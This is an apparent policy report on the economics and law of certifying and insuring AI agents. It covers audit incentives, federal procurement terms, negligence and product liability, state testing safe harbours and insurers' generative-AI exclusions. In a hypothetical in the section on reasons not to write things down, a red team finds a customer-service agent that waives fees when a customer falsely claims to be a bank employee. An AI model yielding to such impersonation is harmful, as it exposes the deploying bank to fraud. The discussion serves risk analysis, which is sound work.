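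The lax auditor makes the badge uninformative to the bank, because both vendors can now gain $130,000 from one. If the bank thought half of all vendors were careful, it should think the same of vendors with the badge. Even the careful vendor is tempted to switch, since the lax auditor would save it $40,000 a year. The cost of its own errors may keep it with the honest auditor, whose audit prevents 25 errors a year. The honest audit is the better buy if the vendor bears more than $1,600 of the cost of each error. A vendor that bears only $1,000 would be better off with the lax badge.

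A certificate also has to be harder to fake when more buyers rely on it, because a vendor can show the same one to all of them. If ten similar banks required it, the certificate would be worth $1.5 million a year to a vendor, so even a careless one would pay $200,000 to get it. If the vendor spent that money on repairs, the banks would get a decent agent and have no reason to complain. But if it spent the money on coaching the agent to pass a familiar set of prompts, the certificate would no longer help the banks tell careful vendors from careless ones.

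The signal also works only if earning it costs the careless vendor more than the careful one. A test of 5,000 ordinary conversations would not create that difference, because even the unaudited agent would probably pass without repairs. The extra $140,000 would have to come mostly from controls that take a careless vendor a lot of work to build, such as transaction caps, reliable logs and human approval of large refunds. The auditor would also have to check that the controls work.

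### What is known about sales

Nearly all the evidence that AI certificates win contracts comes from companies that sell or hold them. AIUC's supporters use Ada, which sells AI agents for customer service, as their main example. Why You Should Join credits Ada's AIUC-1 certification with helping to "unblock" a deal with one of the world's largest social media platforms. Ada's own account, *Can I trust this AI agent?* (Johnson, 2025), adds that before the platform committed, its staff also ran their own adversarial tests.

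The buyer in this deal still ran its own tests despite the certificate. The certificate may have helped Ada reach the testing stage or shortened the tests, or the buyer might have signed after its own tests without it. The two accounts don't show which, since neither includes the price, the length of the negotiations or what competing vendors offered. Ada also helped to develop AIUC-1 as a "founding technical contributor", so it has a reason to praise the standard.

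*Why You Should Join* reports that 29% of vendors have lost a new deal because they lacked a compliance certification, and that 72% have undergone an audit specifically to win a client. It does not name the survey behind these figures, which seem to cover compliance certificates in general. The figures suggest that buyers often ask for certificates, which is plausible given the history of SOC 2, but they do not show how many extra contracts an AI certificate brings in.

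Johnson also writes that 44% of organisations were piloting AI in 2025 but only about 10% had moved those pilots into full production, and blames a lack of trust. Trust is probably part of the explanation, but a pilot can also stall because the product is expensive, works badly or does not fit the company's other software, and a certificate would not fix those problems.

*Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reported that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate at AIUC's launch, though the press releases suggest more uniform reactions. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to pursue AIUC-1 would be that its buyers are asking for it, though an early certificate might also help the vendor frame the conversation about security.

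Several holders have advertised being early. Ada was the first certified AI customer service platform, and Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. KPMG followed in August as the first of the Big Four accounting firms. In November BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These companies evidently think the certificate sets them apart. If so, it will lose part of its sales value as their competitors get certified. Vendors will have to keep paying for it anyway, because by then those without it may lose sales.

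Vendors' spending on compliance software is the closest thing to independent evidence that certificates help win contracts. Asplund, of the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that Vanta, which sells such software, reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in April 2026, about 69% more than a year earlier. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much if it never helped them sell. But most of that spending is probably for ordinary security certificates, and it could reflect a requirement that every competitor meets, which would give nobody an advantage.

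If the invented vendor bought its $60,000 certificate only to win the bank's $150,000 contract, the certificate would have to raise the vendor's chance of winning by 40 percentage points to cover its cost. With ten such banks, a rise of 4 points at each would be enough. None of the sellers' accounts compares win rates or prices with and without a certificate. A vendor could roughly estimate the effect by comparing its own sales before and after certification, though a better product or a larger sales team could also increase sales. It is plausible that AI certificates win contracts, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

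### What government buyers ask for

Governments publish many of their purchasing rules, so it is easier to see what they demand. In April 2025 the Trump administration issued two memoranda on how US federal agencies should use and buy AI. Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts* explains that they set stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses, those that could affect people's rights or safety. The requirements include tests before deployment, impact assessments and continuous monitoring. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum practices. A vendor that already has test results and monitoring records should find it easier to sell to these agencies.

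The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed more detailed terms in March 2026. The draft would have required contractors to supply documentation consistent with the NIST framework on request, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). After two rounds of comments, the GSA issued a revised clause on 28 September. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 October and applies when the government buys a system that relies materially on a large language model and will handle government data.

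The GSA does not rely on certificates alone. The government reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and to suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reported that contractors must also provide documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Without a clear definition, vendors cannot prepare well for that assessment.

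Some of the other terms resemble controls in AIUC-1. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists human oversight and intervention, a summary of the steps the system recorded, and an audit trail. Contractors must also report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovery. A vendor that had already built such controls for an AIUC-1 audit would have less to do, but it would still have to provide them to the government, whatever certificate it held.

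Certificates help more directly when a contractor has to vet its subcontractors. According to Legal 500, the contractor can use their attestations and existing audit or certification materials to show that it did so. If the hypothetical vendor sold its agent to a federal agency, it might save work by collecting its model provider's certificates. The vendor would still be responsible for meeting the clause, even though it does not control the underlying model.

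The government also accepted a limit on contractors' liability for decommissioning costs. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order, FedScoop reported. A private buyer such as the bank could negotiate for similar rights to test and suspend the agent, though most buyers have less bargaining power than the US government.

### One report for many buyers

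Buyers have good reason to want shared certificates, because without them they would repeat each other's work. Schellman says that purchases slow down when each customer does its own risk assessment. Schellman sells the alternative, but the complaint is reasonable. Suppose 20 banks are considering the invented agent, and each would spend $15,000 to check the same logs, access controls and staff procedures. Together they would spend $300,000, five times the cost of the audit, and the vendor's engineers would answer the same questions 20 times. More than 60 security leaders from large companies have joined AIUC's consortium, by AIUC's count, so at least some buyers seem to want a common standard.

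The saving is largest for facts that are the same for every customer, such as whether the vendor's staff can read stored conversations. It is much smaller for facts that depend on the customer, such as each bank's refund limit. The social media platform that bought from Ada seems to have divided the work roughly this way, since it had the certificate and also ran custom tests.

The main objection is that many buyers check for the badge but never read the report. Zeltser describes how this happened with SOC 2. Vendors have an incentive to leave their weakest processes out of the audit and to choose an audit period that avoids known problems, and a buyer who looks only for the badge will not notice. Gartner analyst Jay Heiser had warned about the same habit with SAS 70. Datamation quoted him advising buyers not to take a claimed certification as adequate proof of security and to read the assessor's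 report thoroughly, including its scope.

Each of the 20 banks has some reason not to read the audit report carefully. Reading it takes an expert's time, and if the other 19 banks read it carefully, the vendor will have to buy a proper audit anyway. If all 20 reason this way, nobody reads the report, and a lax auditor's $20,000 badge sells as well as one from an honest auditor.

Using a lax auditor can lose a vendor money even if only some banks read the report. Suppose ten banks are ready to buy, each contract is worth the illustrative $150,000, and any bank that reads the report recognises a lax audit and refuses to buy. The careful vendor saves $40,000 by using the lax auditor, so it would lose money on the switch if banks that read the report made up more than about 3% of its sales. The careless vendor saves $180,000, so paying for the honest audit becomes the better choice only when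 that share exceeds 12%, or roughly one bank in eight.

This assumes that an expert can recognise a lax audit from the report, which is difficult if the lax auditor has copied the wording of a good report. It may be easier for someone who sees many reports. The start-up Delve, for example, allegedly produced 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports, and a reader who compared any two of them would have had good reason to ask questions.

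## How testing and certification change legal liability

After an accident, lawyers for the injured person can demand a copy of the audit report and may read it closely, even if the bank never opened it before the sale. The report may help the vendor by showing that the vendor took precautions, or hurt it by showing that the vendor knew about the fault. How much the report helps depends first on the kind of claim.

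### Negligence, defects and broken promises

Suppose the bank's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that she can make a loan payment late without a fee, and she loses money. She might sue the bank or the vendor for negligence. She would have to prove that the company breached its duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and that the breach caused her loss. An audit is relevant because it is itself a precaution and usually leads to others.

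Product liability makes sellers pay for harm that their defective products cause. In its strict form, it applies however careful the seller was. American courts are less strict about design defects, since most require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An audit report can therefore hurt the seller as well as help, because the repairs it recommends may describe such a design. It is also unclear whether the American rules cover software. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the standard restatement of those rules, which covers "tangible personal property", and software is not obviously tangible. A federal judge in Florida nevertheless let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go ahead in May 2025.

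A contract claim depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised that an AI agent could not issue a refund above $100 and the agent refunds $5,000, the vendor has broken its promise, however careful it was.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | What an audit does for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The vendor took too little care, and this caused the harm | Provides evidence of care |
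| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Reduces the number of defects, but does not excuse the rest |
| Breach of contract | The vendor broke a promise | Very little, unless the promise was to be audited |

Contract claims probably matter most for the invented vendor. A customer-service agent's mistakes usually cause financial loss rather than injury or property damage. American courts often reject negligence claims between businesses over purely financial losses, and expect businesses to deal with such risks in their contracts. Someone who relied on a careless false statement may still be able to sue, and an airline passenger won the best-known chatbot case on that basis.

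### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbour while the employee who should have been on board was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* × *L* should count only the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

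Assume now that the $4,000 cost of each of the invented agent's errors falls on the bank and its customers. The audit costs $60,000 and prevents 25 of the 50 yearly errors, or $100,000 of expected harm. Skipping it therefore looks careless. If the audit cost $120,000, skipping it would be reasonable by this test, even though the agent does $200,000 of harm a year, because the audit would still prevent only half of that. The vendor would not need a second audit either, if that cost another $60,000 and prevented only five more errors. (All these figures are illustrative.)

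The formula counts losses no matter who bears them, so liability might lead a vendor to buy an audit that does not otherwise pay for itself. The table shows the vendor's yearly costs if every victim with a good claim sues and wins.

| Rule | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $60,000 |
| Negligence | $100,000, for the 25 errors the audit would have prevented | $60,000 |
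| Strict liability | $200,000, for all 50 errors | $160,000 |

An audit leaves the vendor $40,000 better off under either negligence or strict liability, so both rules give it the same incentive to audit. The victims pay for the 25 errors that happen despite the audit under negligence, whereas the vendor pays for them under strict liability.

But many victims never sue, and some never notice the error. As before, liability alone makes the audit worthwhile only if the vendor bears at least $2,400 of each $4,000 error, or 60% of the losses.

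Causation is another obstacle, because in most civil cases the claimant has to prove that the vendor's failure more likely than not caused her loss. If an audit would have prevented exactly half of all errors, a customer who knows only that statistic can't show that it would probably have prevented the error that harmed her. She needs evidence about her own case, such as a log of the agent sending a refund that a cap would have stopped. If the vendor kept no logs, she may have no such evidence.

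In practice, courts rarely apply this formula, because judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and because nobody knew the error rate in advance. The formula is still a good guide to the customer's lawyer's argument that a precaution costing far less than the loss would have prevented it.

### Why a certificate rarely decides a case

A company can follow its industry's normal practice and still be negligent. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

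The same reasoning applies to a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate shows that the vendor met a standard that some knowledgeable people consider adequate. The customer's lawyer can reply that the standard made human review of high-risk answers optional, that the vendor left it out, and that a review would have caught the mistake. A vendor without a certificate is not automatically negligent, but its position will get harder to defend if most of its competitors have one.

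A certificate is most useful if the auditor examined the precaution at issue. Suppose the agent sends a $5,000 refund two weeks after an auditor tested the transaction cap in the bank's set-up. The auditor's records would be strong evidence that the vendor took care, and might help show that the bank changed the cap afterwards. An audit of an older model in a different set-up would be much weaker evidence. The vendor may also need the auditor to testify, since American courts are wary of statements made outside court.

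Mukherjee and Chang argue that courts should treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took, because the system's autonomy makes it harder to trace harm to a human decision. Caps, approval steps and logs would then count for more than a certificate. This is a scholarly proposal, and a jury would still have to decide how much safety architecture was enough.

### Two lawsuits over false statements

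In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

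Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts. It is also weak evidence about the legal value of testing, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Good test records might have helped, but they would have had to outweigh the fact that the correct policy was on another page of the same website.

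Moffatt sued the deployer, not the software supplier. The bank's customers would probably do the same, since they know the bank and may never have heard of the vendor. They could not sue the agent itself. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the law treats AI as property, which has no duties and cannot be a defendant.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025, seeking at least $110 million. It alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. No court had decided by late 2025 whether Google was liable, so the case shows only that companies may have to defend against such claims.

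Google built the model, the product and the website, so it had nobody else in the supply chain to blame. Much may depend on the degree of fault Wolf River has to prove. If negligence is enough, Google's tests and the speed of its corrections would be central evidence. If Wolf River has to prove that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, the complaints Google had already received would matter more than its tests.

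The worst incidents have become more serious since Moffatt's flight. Trout and colleagues trace them from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths and the unauthorised practice of law in 2025 and 2026.

### State laws that mention testing

Some lawmakers have tried to make the legal value of testing more predictable by creating safe harbours, rules that fully or partly protect a company if it followed specified practices. The American versions differ a lot.

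| Law | Effect of testing or verification | Where it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | A company that finds a violation by testing is not liable for it | Suits by the attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | Nowhere | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Verification is admissible as evidence | Private suits over injury or property damage | Pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
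| California, SB 813 | Certification would have been a defence | Private suits over injury or property damage | Failed |

Texas has the wording most generous to defendants. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming. Courts must also presume that a company used reasonable care until somebody proves otherwise. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot cure is $80,000 to $200,000, so one timely discovery could save more than the $60,000 cost of the hypothetical audit.

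The protection is narrow, however. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, apart from a small role for licensing agencies, and the act does not affect a customer's negligence claim. Most of its bans also concern intent, such as deploying AI in order to encourage violence or discriminate unlawfully, so an agent that sends the wrong refund by mistake violates none of them. The bank has even less exposure, because a federally insured bank that follows banking law counts as complying with the ban on discrimination.

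Lawyers disagree about the role of NIST's risk management framework in Texas. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's guidance as a separate defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition attached to a risk review. The grammar favours the second reading, because the NIST clause ends with the words "an internal review process". A company therefore seems to need NIST compliance if it finds a violation through its own review, but not if it finds one through red teaming.

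Oddly, the Texas defence also does not expressly require the company to fix what its testers found. A vendor would be unwise to rely on this, because the attorney general can seek up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues, and knowingly leaving a harmful system running makes it easier to argue that the company intended the harm.

Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI act offered a defence to companies that found and cured violations through tests such as red teaming, if they also followed a recognised risk framework. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement drops the duties to carry out impact assessments and maintain a risk management framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark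 Colorado AI Act* (2026). These duties would have created work for assurance firms.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not reward testing, and compliance with it is no defence to a claim under any other law. It requires developers to tell deployers about known risks and limitations, and about updates likely to affect the system's performance. These disclosures are close to what the bank wanted from its vendor. But the law covers only systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to offer a loan, so it mostly excludes routine customer service.

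Within weeks, the Connecticut General Assembly passed two bills creating similar pilots for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI products against safety goals. SB 5, which became *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) in May, set up a pilot that was to start in July 2027. HB 5222, now *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), repealed the section of SB 5 that created that pilot and replaced it with one that starts on 1 October 2027. The state may approve up to five IVOs. Each proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements it will use, so the press release from Fathom, an advocate of the model, is a little misleading when it refers to safety standards set by the state.

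A company can use its verification as evidence only in a private suit over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms within the scope the state approved. The attorney general and state agencies can ignore it. The act also rules out any "presumption, inference or defense in any such action". "Any such action" most naturally refers to the state's enforcement actions. If it also covered private suits, jurors would hear that an IVO had verified the model but could infer nothing from it, so the evidence would be pointless. On either reading, a verified company gets no automatic defence.

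The pilot might even leave the hypothetical vendor worse off than an ordinary audit would. Most of the agent's errors cost people money without injuring anyone or damaging property. If the vendor and the bank went to court over those losses, the act, read literally, would keep the vendor from showing the court its verification, whereas an AIUC-1 report would be subject to the usual rules of evidence. A judge might avoid that result, but the vendor could not count on it.

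Some people expect a stronger defence in Connecticut, possibly because an earlier version of the bill included a safe harbour programme. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), a Senate amendment removed that programme and added the verification pilot, so summaries of the earlier version would describe protection that companies never received.

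Under another part of SB 5, employers cannot defend a discrimination claim by blaming a hiring tool, but courts may consider evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The employer does not need an approved verifier, and the court can judge how good the test was.

California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone furthest. An early version, from 2025, would have given developers an affirmative defence if a state-approved private body had certified their AI. A developer could have defeated a claim by proving that it had the certificate and met the bill's other conditions, whereas a developer whose certificate is only evidence of care still has to persuade the jury that it was careful. The defence would have made certificates extremely valuable, and victims would have borne the losses from certifiers' mistakes.

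Federal action does not seem to have displaced the laws in Texas, Colorado or Connecticut, though it may yet do so. In June 2026, Goodwin mentioned the Trump administration's "efforts to preempt state AI laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing these laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Colorado's law faces the most immediate threat, a pending challenge by the AI company xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the challenge could delay the law. When the Texas governor signed his state's act in June 2025, he attached a statement to the bill saying that state agencies would have to protect their federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement.

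### Europe's stricter rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Excellent audits therefore do not reduce a vendor's liability for a defect.

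Testing still saves the vendor money because it prevents some defects, but the vendor pays for any errors that remain, as in the strict liability row of the earlier table. Test records can also help the vendor argue that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor without useful records could struggle to answer the claim.

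The law provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so it isn't enough that the vendor's own tests found nothing. Finding no fault in 5,000 test conversations would not establish the defence if testing 60,000 would probably have exposed it. The vendor also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, and the provider of a defective model can be liable as the maker of a component.

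The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it, so neither the bank nor most customers who received wrong information about a fee would get anything. The directive matters much more to a vendor whose agent gives medical advice or controls a machine.

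### How contracts move the loss

The bank and the vendor can decide in advance which of them will pay for losses. An indemnity goes further than the warranties and caps described in the discussion of sales, because it is a promise to cover the other party's losses, usually from a lawsuit by a third party. The vendor might agree to reimburse the bank if customers sue over false statements by the agent. Customers are not parties to this agreement, so they can still sue the bank for the full amount.

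Liability caps can leave most of the loss with the company that has the least control over the fault. Suppose a flaw in the underlying model makes the agent misstate fees to thousands of customers, and the bank has to pay them $1 million. The vendor must indemnify the bank, but only up to $100,000. The vendor can in turn recover no more than a year's fees, or $30,000, from the model provider. These figures are illustrative, but caps based on fees are common in software contracts.

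| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $1,000,000 | $100,000 from the vendor | $900,000 |
| Vendor | $100,000 | $30,000 from the model provider | $70,000 |
| Model provider | $30,000 | Nothing | $30,000 |

The model provider was best placed to fix the flaw but bears 3% of the loss. The bank could demand a higher cap on the vendor's liability, but a start-up with $200,000 in its account probably could not pay a $1 million claim. The bank might instead ask the vendor to carry insurance, or accept the cap and demand tests, logs and the right to switch the agent off. An audit can partly replace an indemnity by reducing the chance of a loss that the vendor could not afford to cover.

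A company can also use its bargaining power to avoid paying for its own carelessness. Colorado's new law limits this by voiding contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions. Courts must instead divide fault between the developer and deployer according to what each did. The restriction doesn't protect deployers who use a system in ways its developer never intended, if the developer supplied the required documentation. Other commercial terms generally remain valid, and companies can still insure themselves against these claims. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks companies should review their AI contracts immediately because of the new law.

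### Reasons not to write things down

A red team might find that the invented agent will waive a fee if a customer claims to be a bank employee. If the vendor postpones the repair recommended in the red team's report to meet a launch date, and a fraudster later uses the trick, the other side can use the report to prove when the vendor knew about the flaw. Without the report, the vendor could argue that it never imagined such an attack.

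A jury may punish this with extra (punitive) damages if it thinks the vendor behaved recklessly. Even a small risk of such damages can change the decision to test. To use illustrative figures again, if a written audit added a 2% yearly chance of $2 million in punitive damages, it would cost the vendor an average of $40,000 a year and cancel its entire gain from the audit. The vendor could avoid most of that risk by making the repairs, but a serious red team often finds more faults than the engineers can fix before launch.

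Even a vendor that follows the Hand formula may be worse off for writing down its calculation. If a repair would cost $100,000 and prevent $20,000 of harm, leaving the fault alone is reasonable under the formula. But W. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if they had weighed the cost of a safety measure against its benefits. The experiment used invented cases about cars, so the size of the effect may differ for software, but the result suggests that lawyers have some reason to dislike written risk assessments.

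The best evidence of what lawyers do about this comes from cybersecurity. Companies often try to protect their investigations with legal privilege, which lets them withhold confidential legal advice and some material prepared for a lawsuit from opponents. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often directed the response to a breach and told investigators not to recommend improvements. Lawyers also restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and increasingly asked for no written report. As a result, the people responsible for preventing further breaches learned less from the investigations.

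In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned the report from the security firm Mandiant. The court thought the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. Lawyers reacted to such rulings by separating their investigations further from their clients' ordinary business, which made the findings less useful to those clients.

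An AI audit will probably be even harder to keep from claimants. The vendor buys it partly for a business purpose, to win customers, and showing the report to the bank makes it hard to call confidential. The vendor could commission two examinations, a mild one for customers and a frank one through its lawyers, but the bank would then see the less informative report.

A company that avoids testing altogether can still be liable. A court can find it negligent for what it should have known, and under the Hand formula can treat skipping a $60,000 audit as the careless act. Other rules require some records anyway. From 2027, developers covered by Colorado's law must give deployers a list of known limitations and keep records for at least three years. When investigating a complaint, the Texas attorney general can ask a company for its performance metrics, its system's known limitations and a description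 of its monitoring.

Schwarcz and his colleagues proposed that confidentiality should not depend on whether lawyers are involved, so that a company could investigate a breach properly without arranging the work around a future lawsuit. Companies would then have much less reason to give briefings orally or avoid written reports. But victims may need the confidential documents to prove their case, particularly against a company that ignored what it found.

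A narrower remedy is to protect companies that repair faults. American federal courts already bar claimants from using a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule doesn't stop claimants from using a report written before the accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency goes further by reducing penalties for companies that discover a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. A similar rule for AI would improve on the Texas defence, since a company would have to fix the fault to benefit.

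Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. Vendors could then learn from each other's failures without being identified to potential claimants. They also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would give vendors a financial reason to record details that their lawyers might prefer to keep out of writing.

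## What business insurance covers when AI causes a loss

A bank that doubts its vendor could pay a large claim can require the vendor to carry insurance. The vendor probably already has several policies, but they may not mention AI. Whether they would pay for an AI agent's mistake depends mostly on the kind of harm the mistake causes.

### The policies a vendor already has

Commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy for American businesses, pays when the policyholder injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. It might pay if an AI-controlled forklift hit a visitor. It generally does not pay for purely financial losses, which make up most of the losses an AI customer-service agent causes.

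Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions insurance, pays when a client loses money because of a mistake in the policyholder's work. Technology companies buy a version that covers faulty software and services, and the hypothetical vendor would probably claim on this policy first. Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and attacks on computer systems, including the policyholder's own costs. Directors' and officers' insurance covers lawsuits against the people who run a company, such as a suit by investors who say executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do.

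Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology, so one AI system can lead to claims under several policies. If a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, the company needs its employment practices policy, but if the tool leaks their CVs, the company needs its cyber policy. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the insurer Chubb, likewise tells risk managers to expect many AI incidents to look like familiar claims, such as privacy breaches and negligent advice.

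Silent coverage is insurance that may pay for AI losses because the policy neither includes nor excludes them by name. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports general agreement that today's broad business policies cover AI. A vendor pays nothing extra for this cover, but it might sign contracts on the assumption that it has $5 million of cover and find out only after a loss that its insurer reads the policy differently.

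Insurers dislike silent coverage because it exposes them to risks they never charged for. In Chaucer and Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), Chaucer's head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, worries that AI "starts to distort coverage lines it was never priced for". A single mistake can also reach far more people than it used to. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* compares an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a bad chatbot answer, which may reach thousands.

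Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the last of them settled only in 2024. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, began to require property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). Insurers now seem to be doing the same with AI. Some are adding exclusions, and others sell affirmative coverage, which expressly covers specified AI losses.

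### Verisk's three exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that many American insurers use. Three of its optional endorsements on generative AI, which insurers can attach to a policy to change its terms, took effect in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the coverage each one removes.

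| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, some invasions of privacy, and copyright infringement in an advertisement. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured her, an insurer that had attached CG 40 48 might still have to pay, but one that had attached CG 40 47 probably would not. Either endorsement would remove cover for a defamation claim like the one Wolf River Electric brought against Google.

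All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses" such as text, images, audio, video or code (CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion*, 2025). A customer-service agent clearly fits this definition. A fraud detector that only produces a score might also fit if a court decided that a score was a "response". Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* notes that insurers' definitions do not separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys, so the vendor could not avoid an exclusion by arguing that another company trained the model.

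Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI is broader than an exclusion of claims "for" a particular loss, and may reach losses with only an incidental connection to AI. If a delivery driver hit a pedestrian while following a route that a chatbot suggested, the insurer could at least argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

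Even so, the endorsements would make little difference to the hypothetical vendor. They remove cover for injuries, property damage and defamation, but its agent mostly causes financial losses that general liability insurance would not have paid for anyway.

### How many policies have an exclusion

Many insurers have permission to use AI exclusions, but it is much less clear how many use them. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to an investigation by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

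The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force, up from no records in mid-2025. These are filing records, so an insurer that files the same form in 30 states could presumably account for 30 of them. The count does not show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies.

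An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's endorsements, told Carrier Management in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Four months later, Bloomberg Law still called the rollout limited. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, a figure that now looks much too high.

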